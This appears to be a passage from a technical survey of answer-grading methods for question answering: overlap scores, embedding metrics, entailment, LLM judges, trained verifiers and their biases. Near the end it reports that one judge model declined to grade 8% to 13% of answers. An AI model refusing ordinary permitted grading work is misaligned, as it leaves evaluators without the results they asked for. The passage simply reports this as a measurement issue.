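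BEM was trained only on answers copied from a passage, so using it to score systems that write freely is risky. Language models invent details such as a middle name or a more precise date, and in a small experiment BEM generally accepted answers with such additions, even when nothing supported them.

BEM can also fail on questions unlike SQuAD's. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)*, graded 1,688 answers to ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect in which many questions offer two alternatives. BEM matched their grades only 58% of the time, while token-level F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 matched them 96% of the time. BEM or BERTScore accepted wrong answers such as "more" for "less" and "Wednesday" for "Thursday".

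PEDANTS, Li and colleagues' proposed alternative, combines word overlap with rules from quiz competitions. One small classifier predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when". Another predicts which of seven grading rules applies, such as accepting well-known aliases or requiring exact dates. A third uses these predictions, the words themselves, and the token-level precision, recall and F1 to judge whether the answer is correct. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5, but the rules accept the first and reject the second. The training data combined Bulian and colleagues' 9,090 examples with 3,989 more, mostly from GPT-4.

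On GPT-3.5's answers to NQ-Open, PEDANTS agreed with people 89% of the time, against 78% for exact match, 73% for BERTScore and 59% for F1. The gain over exact match was smaller for Flan-T5, an older model that answers briefly, where PEDANTS agreed with people 93% of the time and exact match 89%. PEDANTS grades 10,000 answers in a minute on an ordinary processor and takes up 5 megabytes of disk space.

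PEDANTS still makes errors because it relies on shared words. It often rejects "reduce display luminosity" when the reference is "dim the screen brightness", and it fails to match "02/2018" with "Feb, 2018". A larger neural classifier did better than PEDANTS on the full-sentence answers of MS MARCO.

Li and colleagues also collected 504 hard answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, half of them correct. Exact match agreed with the expert verdicts more often than any other method, but it scored just 50%, by rejecting every answer.

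### Asking whether one answer implies the other

Entailment models address logic more directly. Given two texts, they predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A two-way test accepts a candidate only if it and the reference imply each other. If the reference is "the bridge was unsafe", then "crossing the bridge was dangerous" should pass and "the bridge was safe" should fail, however many words it shares with the reference.

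The two-way test is stricter than answer equivalence because it rejects a candidate that improves on the reference. The long answer about Warsaw's flora implies that location is the reason, but "location" doesn't imply the long answer. Testing only whether the candidate implies the reference would accept the Warsaw answer, but it would also accept "inspectors found serious cracks and the mayor had hidden them", even if the mayor hadn't hidden them.

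A short answer such as "secondary school" isn't a statement, so it can't imply anything. A program first has to combine it with the question to make a sentence such as "Secondary school teachers are retiring the most". Bulian and colleagues mention a 2021 method that does this to check answers when no reference exists, and suggest that something similar could compare a candidate with a reference.

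### Shared words still raise the score

Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, tested BERTScore on question answering. Two of them rated 1,300 system answers that did not exactly match the reference, using a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely each answer captured the reference's information. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with those ratings.

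| Dataset | Best older metric | BERTScore | BERTScore with question and passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (stories) | METEOR, 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| SemEval (everyday situations) | METEOR, 0.642 | 0.406 | 0.415 |
| ROPES (cause and effect) | F1, 0.591 | 0.448 | 0.434 |

BERTScore did worse than the best older metric on every dataset, although it beat BLEU and ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA. Letting the embeddings depend on the question and passage did not significantly improve it. Some answers can't be judged without the passage, however. For example, "two men" is a perfect answer where the reference says "drug dealers", but only because the story is about two men who deal drugs.

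Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, used a linear model to explain the scores of BERT-based metrics by a human rating of meaning, similarity of grammar, similarity of word forms, and the share of words in common. On translation data, with everything on the same scale, shared words had a weight of 0.61 for BERTScore and human ratings had a weight of 0.27. For BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings, the weights were 0.30 for shared words and 0.48 for the ratings. Training on human ratings seems to reduce the reliance on shared words without removing it.

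They then used several metrics to compare each of 1,452 original sentences with a paraphrase that shared few of its words and with a copy whose nouns were shuffled. For "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", the paraphrase said that a shark had injured a 13-year-old who was diving for lobsters, and the shuffled version ended "on dive lobster in California". The shuffled sentences clearly scored higher. A reader can still work out what happened in this shuffled example, so the result isn't always as bad as it sounds.

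A second test used 100 cases from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words. The wrong sentences were fluent, and some reversed the facts, for example by swapping which company had bought the other. On average, the metrics slightly favored the true paraphrase. This test was easier than the first because the paraphrases shared nearly as many words with the original as the wrong sentences did.

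Zhang and colleagues had also used PAWS to test whether BERTScore could tell real paraphrases from pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore's AUROC was 0.685, compared with 0.536 for ROUGE-L, 0.527 for BLEU and 0.5 for guessing. It still scores a false paraphrase above a real one about three times in ten. A BERT model trained on ordinary paraphrases scored 0.351, worse than guessing, but rose to 0.831 after training that included PAWS pairs. Models that use embeddings can therefore learn to judge word order if their training examples require it.

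### Negation, numbers and names

More recent tests show that the weaknesses persist. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined agent systems that use a cut-off on the cosine similarity of embeddings. Like earlier tests, it first compared edits that reversed a statement's meaning with rewordings that preserved it. In all 180 comparisons, the rewording moved the embedding further than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

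The comparison was uneven because reversing a sentence's meaning changes a word or two, while rewording it changes many. When the study controlled for the number of shared words, the reversal moved the embedding more than the rewording did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Negation does affect embeddings, but the number of changed words usually has a larger effect. Grading answers has the same imbalance, since correct answers come in many wordings and a wrong one may differ from the reference by a single "not".

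*SAGE* (2025) tested how embedding models rank altered copies of long documents. A copy with superficial damage, such as every tenth character missing, should score above a summary, and the summary should score above a copy whose meaning has changed, such as one with all its words in random order. The result is the share of documents that meet a condition, averaged over three such conditions. Google's gemini-embedding-001 got between 0.30 and 0.33 on three collections, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large between 0.12 and 0.31, and Jaccard similarity, which measures shared words, between 0.13 and 0.19. These results are all low, since a metric that always met one condition and never met the other two would get 0.33.

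These scores also handle numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) changes the figures in financial sentences and checks whether BERTScore falls further when the new figure is further from the original. Based on its findings, it warns against using BERTScore for financial figures. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that SAS gives "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other. SAS takes both answers as one text, so its score can depend on their order.

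Names were the most common cause of SAS's errors on NQ-Open answers that people had marked as correct. SAS can match some abbreviations, and scores "the NFL" 0.90 against "National Football League", while BERTScore gives 0.43. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus trained a version of BERTScore on nearly 40,000 name pairs for American public figures. Its rank correlation with human labels on NQ-Open rose from 0.45 to 0.51 for answer pairs that shared words, and from 0.23 to 0.26 for those that didn't.

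### Similar is not the same as equivalent

Most of these metrics return a number, so using them to grade answers as correct or incorrect requires a threshold, as it does with F1. Wang and colleagues used a threshold to turn BERTScore values into verdicts.

The best threshold differs between metrics and datasets. Li and colleagues found that BERTScore was above 0.75 for most of their ROPES answers, right or wrong. A cut-off of 0.80 agreed with people 77% of the time and one of 0.95 agreed 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had noticed the narrow range and offered a way to stretch it. They scored a million random pairs of sentences, took the average b, and rescaled each score:

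$$\hat{F}=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

If b were 0.80, a score of 0.84 would become 0.20. This makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change their order, so a wrong answer that scored above a right one still does.

When a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, no threshold can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. The figures from Bulian and colleagues fit this explanation. Choosing the best threshold raised F1's agreement with people by seven points but BERTScore's by less than one, so BERTScore's main problem was how it ranked the answers.

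The scores rank answers in the wrong order because they measure similarity rather than equivalence. "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are very similar, since they are the same kind of word and fit the same sentences, but an answer that gives the wrong day is wrong. Similarity is also a matter of degree, and unlike equivalence, it doesn't depend on the question.

Almost any answer to a question will resemble the reference somewhat, because both are about the same subject. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that try to recover language from brain recordings, found that even fixed outputs that ignored the recordings got substantial BERTScores.

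### Overlap, embeddings and entailment on the same answers

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers with all three kinds of metric. Four language models answered each of 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in under 50 words. The reference for each question was a summary of the human replies, written by Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the lowest and highest average score among the four models, in percent. MoverScore also compares embeddings, but it measures how far one text's word embeddings must move to match the other's.

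| Score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 6.9 | 13.2 |
| MoverScore | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| BERTScore | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Entailment: answer follows from reference | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Entailment: answer contradicts reference | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Entailment: neutral | 85.8 | 90.4 |

Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the meaning of the references while using different words. The study's own examples make this hard to accept. For the question "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?", the reference listed the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. The model instead named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, and the cosine similarity was 99.52%, slightly above the best model's average. Another answer was a bare list of common office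 words, and it scored 97.95%. The study doesn't report a figure for unrelated pairs, so 99% could be close to what any two texts on the same topic would get.

The references also explain some of the disagreement. Many of them describe a discussion instead of answering the question, with openings such as "Replies highlighted varied preferences". A direct answer would share few words with such a description and would rarely follow from it. The entailment test also checked only whether the answer followed from the reference, which penalises any answer that adds something.

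The three kinds of metric don't agree on which model is best. Mistral 7B came first on BERTScore, MoverScore and cosine similarity, while Llama came first on BLEU-1, perhaps partly because it wrote the references. Gemma 2 9B came last on BLEU-1, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MoverScore but had the highest share of answers that followed from the reference. The study has no human grades to settle which ranking is right, only one author's check of a tenth of the references. Amelia Earhart is a good answer to the question about mysteries, but neither BLEU's near-zero score nor the 99.52% shows that.

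## Can a language model decide whether two answers mean the same?

A current language model can usually tell whether two short factual answers mean the same, and it makes far fewer mistakes than overlap scores. It is less reliable when the candidate answer is long, the reference answer is wrong, or the instructions don't cover a case. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. It needs no training examples for the task. A developer writes the grading rules in ordinary language, and a program sends them to a general-purpose model with each answer and reads back a label.

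### What goes into a judge prompt

A prompt for the bridge question would have five parts:

1. The question: "Why did the city close the bridge?"
2. The reference answer: "the bridge was unsafe".
3. The candidate answer.
4. The rules, which at a minimum accept any wording that gives the same information and reject anything that contradicts the reference.
5. A fixed set of labels, with an instruction to return only the label, so that a program can count the results.

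A well-known published grader is the one for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT give each answer one of three labels. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither fully contains nor contradicts the reference. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it adds a second scorer, while "I don't know" is not attempted.

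Most of the prompt is examples of how to grade recurring cases. Misspelled names are accepted. A candidate can leave out what the question implies, so "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. Numbers have to be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is 120k, 124k is correct but 113k isn't. One example seems to break that rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m.

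Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used two labels for a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, first copies the final answer out of the response, then explains whether it differs from the reference in any meaningful way, and then answers yes or no. The prompt forbids the judge to solve the problem itself or to argue for a different answer. Ambiguous answers count as wrong, and numbers get a small margin of error. In the paper's example, the reference and the candidate are

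$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}$$

The judge used a half-angle identity to show that the two are equal, which no overlap score could do.

Simpler equivalences can go into the prompt as explicit rules. The yes-or-no prompt in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), for example, accepts "ten" for 10 and "(B)" for B.

### The four bridge answers

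Under SimpleQA's rules, a judge that makes no mistakes should return these labels:

| Candidate | Character F1 | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing it was dangerous | 0.65 | correct | "It" means the bridge, and a bridge that is dangerous to cross is unsafe |
| the bridge was safe | 0.94 | incorrect | It contradicts the reference |
| she bought fresh bread | 0.76 | not attempted | It neither gives the reference's information nor contradicts it |
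| bridge unsafe the was | 1.00 | correct | The meaning is recoverable, and the rules ignore grammar and word order |

SimpleQA labels the bread sentence "not attempted" only because it uses that label for any answer the other two don't cover. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt with the same three labels but keeps "not attempted" for refusals and answers too vague to make a claim. The bread sentence would therefore be labeled incorrect, though it gets no credit under either definition.

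The scrambled answer passes because SimpleQA ignores grammar and word order. That is sensible here because the answer is a pair of names, and its four words fit together in only one way. But a judge shouldn't accept "Brazil Germany beat" for "Germany beat Brazil", because a reader can't tell who won. If readability also matters, a separate question to the judge can cover it.

Like an overlap score, a judge with one reference can't credit a different correct reason for the closure. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only questions with a single right answer. They didn't allow "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The question had to ask which city or which company.

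### Agreement with human graders

Several recent projects had people grade the same answers as the judge:

- *QuArch* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade free responses to questions about computer architecture.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that have an official answer.
- *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o with a prompt written for wordy answers.

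The table adds two 2023 results from Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as the judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Answers | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Computer architecture, free response | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| Legal questions | 88.3% (kappa 0.74) | kappa 0.88 |
| Wordy chatbot answers | 90.2% and 86.0% with two raters (kappa 0.81 and 0.73) | 95.7% (kappa 0.92) |
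| Short answers from FiD, 2023 | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Long answers from Bing Chat, 2023 | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The judge's kappa of 0.74 on legal questions comes from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts.

*QuArch* concludes that the judge is eminently suitable because it agreed with the experts' consensus 89.4% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 90.9% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because the consensus is less noisy than one expert's opinion. The two experts disagreed on 84 of 925 responses, and a third expert's vote then decided between them. Each of the first two was outvoted about 42 times on average, and so matched the consensus about 95% of the time. That figure is slightly too high because each expert's own vote helped to form the consensus. Even so, the judge probably made about twice as many errors as one expert.

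On legal questions, the judge mostly erred by rejecting answers that people had accepted. These made up 10.8% of all answers, while only 0.9% were answers that the judge accepted and people had rejected. As a result, the judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while human graders put it at 72.0%. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the reference but less specific.

A judge can look accurate overall while many of its rejections are wrong. Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA gradings, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect, 15 of them mistakenly. Those 15 mistakes are 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the rejections, because nearly all of the person's answers were right.

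The 2023 judge, GPT-3.5, did much worse on long answers. On Bing Chat's answers, it agreed with people 69.5% of the time, while a search for the reference string agreed with them 82.3% of the time. Newer judges do better. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, found that Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often.

Length still matters for essays. *BenGER* (2026) tests long written solutions to problems in German law. The judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the average from human reviewers who didn't know who had written the solutions, but errors can cancel out in an average. The judge's scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by language models. GPT-5.4-mini also passed a formal test of whether it could replace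 a human expert on the human-written solutions, but failed it on the model-written ones, which are the kind that benchmarks of language models need to grade.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared judges with most of the methods covered so far. They took 998 answers from Wang and colleagues' dataset and had people check 400 of them by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The table's first column of figures is the average score each method gave wrong answers, and the second is the average credit it withheld from right ones. Zero is ideal in both.

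| Method | Score given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Search for the reference in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| LLM judge, two labels | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |

The judges, which used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rejected far fewer right answers than exact match or F1 and accepted far fewer wrong ones than BEM and PEDANTS.

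### Small models trained only to grade

A general-purpose model is larger than the task requires. Developers can instead train a smaller model, called a verifier, only to compare a response with a reference. *xVerify* (2025) trained a series of verifiers, starting at 0.5 billion parameters. The smallest did better on every type of question than CompassJudger-1-32B, a judge model with about 64 times as many parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version reached about 96% accuracy overall. Accuracy fell slightly on datasets and models that the training hadn't covered.

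*CompassVerifier* (2025) reports an even larger effect of training. Its 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 41.3 F1 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. This F1 measures verdicts rather than shared words, combining the share of acceptances that were right with the share of right answers the model accepted.

Mathematics was difficult in both projects because deciding whether two formulas are equal can require a derivation. The best F1 on mathematics in *CompassVerifier* was 80.8%. Answers with several parts in sequence were also hard because every part has to match.

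Some of a verifier's errors are disagreements about unwritten rules, such as how close a number has to be to count as correct. *AutoVerifier* (2026) learns these rules from recurring errors, without retraining the model. On four benchmarks, it outperformed earlier verifiers and a prompt-only version, and it needed fewer calls to its fallback model.

### False details in long answers

A long answer can contain the reference and also contain mistakes, or it can be wrong in convincing detail. When Kamalloo and colleagues re-graded question-answering systems, people rejected 86 of the 301 long answers that InstructGPT wrote without seeing any examples. Of those 86, 47 were rejected because they made a claim that no source supported. One named Jack Nicholson as the best actor of 1975, though he won the Oscar in 1976. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4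 accepted 9.

When InstructGPT graded its own answers, it overrated the long ones and underrated the short ones. It judged 77.1% of its long answers correct, while people judged 71.4% correct. For the short answers it gave after seeing 64 examples, the figures were 67.8% and 75.8%. This suggests that the length or detail of an answer affected its grading, so a bias towards its own text is probably not the main cause of its errors.

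The simplest remedy is a better judge. Replacing InstructGPT with GPT-4 cut these false accepts from 30 to 9. Another remedy is a stricter rule, such as the one in the *Cortex* prompt, which counts an answer as incorrect if it adds a false claim. But the question and the reference usually don't cover the added detail, so the judge can apply this rule only if it already has the relevant information.

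Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite rule in *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned version of SimpleQA. Their judge ignores everything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. To find cases that the original grader judged inconsistently, they ran it ten times on each response, at a setting that makes its output vary, and read the responses on which its verdicts differed most. One recurring pattern was a right answer with extra information, such as a response that named the right governor of Assam but also gave dates for his whole term.

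Ignoring extra details makes the grades more consistent, but it also lets a model add invented details to a right answer without lowering its score. If the mayor had hidden nothing, the answer "The bridge was unsafe, and the mayor had hidden the cracks" would be correct under this rule and incorrect under the *Cortex* rule. Two benchmarks can therefore report different accuracy for the same answers even when both judges follow their instructions perfectly.

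### References that are wrong or out of date

A judge that compares answers with a reference can't be more accurate than the reference allows, unless it overrides the reference. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a real problem, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. The rate is higher for harder material. When Phan and colleagues had experts review samples of *Humanity's Last Exam* and let the question authors reply, the remaining disagreement was 15.4%, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, but if it were wrong in half of the 15.4%, a perfect model would lose almost eight points.

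References can also be incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in Wang and colleagues' dataset are factually correct. This is the main reason the judges in their table withheld so much credit from right answers. In an earlier sample, they found 26 such answers, and judges that saw only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34.

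Their remedy, FactForm, supplies the judge with facts. A model turns the question into Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short note, without seeing the candidate answer, so the candidate can't influence the evidence. The judge then fills in a multiple-choice form, and a program converts the choices into a score. A match with the reference gets full credit. If there is no match, the judge relies on the note, or on its own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the question. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter.

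Right answers lost 0.082 of the credit under FactForm, less than half as much as under the two-label judge, but wrong answers received a higher average score (0.073 against 0.027). Most of the improvement came from answers that the references had wrongly excluded. The plain judge was more accurate on answers that the original dataset marked correct. FactForm is therefore most useful when a team has reason to distrust its references. It also inherits Wikipedia's gaps and errors. Giving the same notes to the ordinary judges reduced their average error by about 0.02.

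The opposite problem is a judge overriding a reference it should have followed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with other names or terms of the same type, then wrote one candidate answer that agreed with the new reference and one that agreed with the old. The judge should accept the first and reject the second. The table shows how often judges were right on a set of science questions.

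| Judge | Original reference (%) | Swapped reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning first | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Rejecting every candidate would score 50%. Llama scored less than that, so it must have accepted at least a quarter of the candidates that contradicted the reference it was given. The drop almost vanished when Lee and colleagues chose a swapped reference that matched the judge's own belief. This shows that the judges could follow the instructions but failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. Larger models weren't consistently better. Detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step helped only a little. Changing the judge helped far more, as the rows for GPT-5 and for Qwen with reasoning show.

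Lee and colleagues used extreme cases, and a judge that occasionally overrules a bad reference may even improve a score. But overruling the reference matters when a fact has changed since the judge's training, or when a test changes facts on purpose. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits facts in documents and checks whether a model gives the updated answer. It reports both ROUGE-L recall and the verdicts of a GPT-5.6 Sol judge, and the same method does best on average by both measures. An overlap score is a useful check here because a string comparison doesn't depend on what a model learned in training.

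### Cases that the prompt leaves open

Small changes to the rules can move a benchmark's results by more than the gap between competing models. SimpleQA summarises its three labels in a single F-score. With c correct answers, i incorrect and n not attempted, it is

$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

so an incorrect answer costs twice as much as one that the judge labels as not attempted. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. Its score is 0.40. If the judge mislabels 30 of the wrong answers as not attempted, the score rises to 0.47 although the model knows nothing more.

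*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the judge often made this kind of mistake with the original prompt. For one model's answers, the judge agreed with human experts on the choice between "incorrect" and "not attempted" only 75.3% of the time. Adding three kinds of counter-example to the prompt raised agreement to 97.6%.

Haas and colleagues changed the grade for answers that list several guesses. The 2024 prompt counts the answer that Barack Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia as incorrect. The 2025 prompt counts a nearly identical answer as not attempted, because it doesn't settle on one pair.

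They also replaced the rule about significant figures with a range for each numeric reference, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a reference of 8,282. Small counts need an exact match, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones get about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. That 1.9-point gain is larger than the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 on the final benchmark. Other models would presumably gain from the ranges too, so the ranking might not change, but scores from the old and new rules aren't comparable.

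### Order, style and favouritism

Judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with correctness. Some have accepted answers with no content at all.

The order of the texts in the prompt can influence a model's judgment. According to *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the Answer Accuracy metric in Ragas uses two prompts that present the question, the reference and the candidate in different orders. The model answers each prompt with 0, 2 or 4, and the program divides both scores by 4 and averages them, so scores of 4 and 2 give 0.75. Averaging should cancel a preference for whichever text comes first, but it can't remove a preference the model shows under both prompts, such as one for longer answers. Feng and colleagues make the same point about running a judge repeatedly, which averages out random variation but leaves consistent errors unchanged.

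Stray text in the candidate can also distract a judge. Bing Chat often ended its answers by asking whether the user wanted to know more, and Wang and colleagues deleted these questions in case the judge tried to answer them. *Humanity's Last Exam* reduces the influence of length and style by making the judge extract the final answer first, and *Cortex* gives the judge only an extracted answer. Extraction works for names and numbers but, as described earlier, it may remove the part of an explanation that matters.

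Many judges favour text from their own model, but this bias is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers deserves better grades. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers. It found that the style of the text and the data used in the judge's later training both affect the bias and can help to reduce it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, takes the average rank that other models give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive result means favouritism, whatever the quality of the answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression with separate terms for a judge's own answers and for those of other models in its family, such as models from the same company.

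In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every multimodal judge tested favoured its own answers even when given references, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker. Nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen models showed a positive bias, but if positive and negative were equally likely, nine or more would be positive by chance about 7% of the time.

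The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different companies. *CAREBench* (2026), which grades responses for risks to children, compared a panel of three judges with each judge alone. Replacing the panel with a single judge changed how the tested models compared with one another no more than rerunning the same grader did, except when the single judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed least with human graders. In this study, the panel mainly protected against one poor judge.

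### Answers that are lists

Some questions have several answers, such as "Which of Bruno Mars's songs were nominated for this award?" A judge that sees two whole lists tends to accept the candidate when most of the items look plausible, and so misses the one that the model invented. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, a set of 9,045 questions with three to ten answers each, grade the items separately:

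1. A program splits the reference and the candidate into items.
2. It measures the word overlap between every reference item and every candidate item, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
3. An LLM judge marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Candidate items without a partner count as incorrect.
4. Precision is the number of correct pairs divided by the number of candidate items. Recall divides it by the number of reference items, and F1 combines the two.

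For the Bruno Mars question, the reference lists "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". Suppose a model answers "Finesse with Cardi B", "Lazy Song", "Uptown Funk" and "24K Magic". The program pairs the first two with the right songs, and the judge should accept both, since the remix is the version with Cardi B. "Treasure" shares no words with either remaining answer, but the program still pairs it with one of them, and the judge rejects the pair. The other answer is left unpaired. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.57.

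With one-to-one pairing, a model gains nothing by naming the same song three times. Pairing also saves money, because two lists of ten items need ten verdicts instead of a hundred. The overlap score is used only to find the most likely partner for each item, which is much easier than deciding whether the two mean the same. The pairing was right 99.7% of the time, and pairing with embeddings instead of overlap changed average scores by less than 0.002.

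Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 items from 571 answers. The language model judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.965 with the human F1, and the judge was slightly stricter than the people. The best model without extended reasoning scored only 36.5%. This isn't evidence that the grading is too harsh, because Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7% when it could read the Wikipedia page that contained the answer.

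Questions that require a particular order also get a stricter score that pairs items by position. If a model has to list the first eight holders of an office and omits only the first, every later name moves up one place and the list scores 0, although its ordinary score would be 0.93.

### Cost, repeatability and retired judges

Judges cost more to run than overlap scores. At list prices, Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer to run a judge twice, or $8 for 10,000 answers. FactForm cost about four times as much. Answers that are lists require more calls, and a full run of *ListQA* takes roughly 27,000 to 90,000 verdicts per model if the model's lists are as long as the references. These costs are small for a final evaluation but can add up for a team that tests after every change.

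Smaller language models may be good enough judges. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded one model's answers with judges of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters instead of their usual 120 billion, and average scores for individual questions differed by at most 0.024.

A judge is also less repeatable than an overlap score. When Feng and colleagues ran their two-label judge twice on the same answers, about 18 verdicts in 1,000 changed. Scores also vary between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra differed from DeepSeek by about 0.02 on average for two of the judge prompts, but it declined to grade 8% to 13% of the answers. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count those answers as wrong or leave them out of the average.

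Suppliers also withdraw models. *SimpleQA Verified* uses the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as its judge and *Humanity's Last Exam* the January 2025 version of o3-mini, which keeps scores comparable as long as those versions are available. Once a version is withdrawn, new models have to be graded by a different judge, and that change could explain a difference between old and new scores. Withdrawal has already affected a model under test. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reported results for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking that Google later retired, and Phan and colleagues replaced the preview with a newer version that ran at a different randomness setting.

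Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran avoided this risk by choosing GPT-OSS-120B, a judge whose weights anyone can download and keep. Teams that use a hosted judge can save every answer they grade so they can regrade them all when the judge changes. At the price Feng and colleagues paid, regrading one model's 2,500 answers to *Humanity's Last Exam* would cost about $2.

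## What can be scored when no reference answer will do?

A judge that compares a candidate with a reference can accept different wording, but it still marks down a correct answer whose content differs from the reference. Many requests have several correct answers with different content. Two programmers can fix the same bug by changing different files, and two engineers can write equally good plans for replacing a bridge that share almost no sentences. Evaluators of such work have to score something other than similarity to a reference. They can run the answer if it is code, check its claims, check it against a list of requirements, or ask experts which answer is better and whether they would accept it.

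### Running the code

A computer can run a program and record the output, so nobody has to compare the program's text with anything. The table shows three ways to write the last line of a function that should add 1 to every number in a list, scored against the first one with spaces ignored.

| Line of code | Character-level F1 | Result for the list 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `return [i + 1 for i in l]` | reference | 2, 3, 4 |
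| `return [i - 1 for i in l]` | 0.94 | 0, 1, 2 |
| `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` | 0.42 | 2, 3, 4 |

The line that subtracts differs from the reference by one character. The last line uses different symbols but does exactly what the reference does, and it gets less than half the score.

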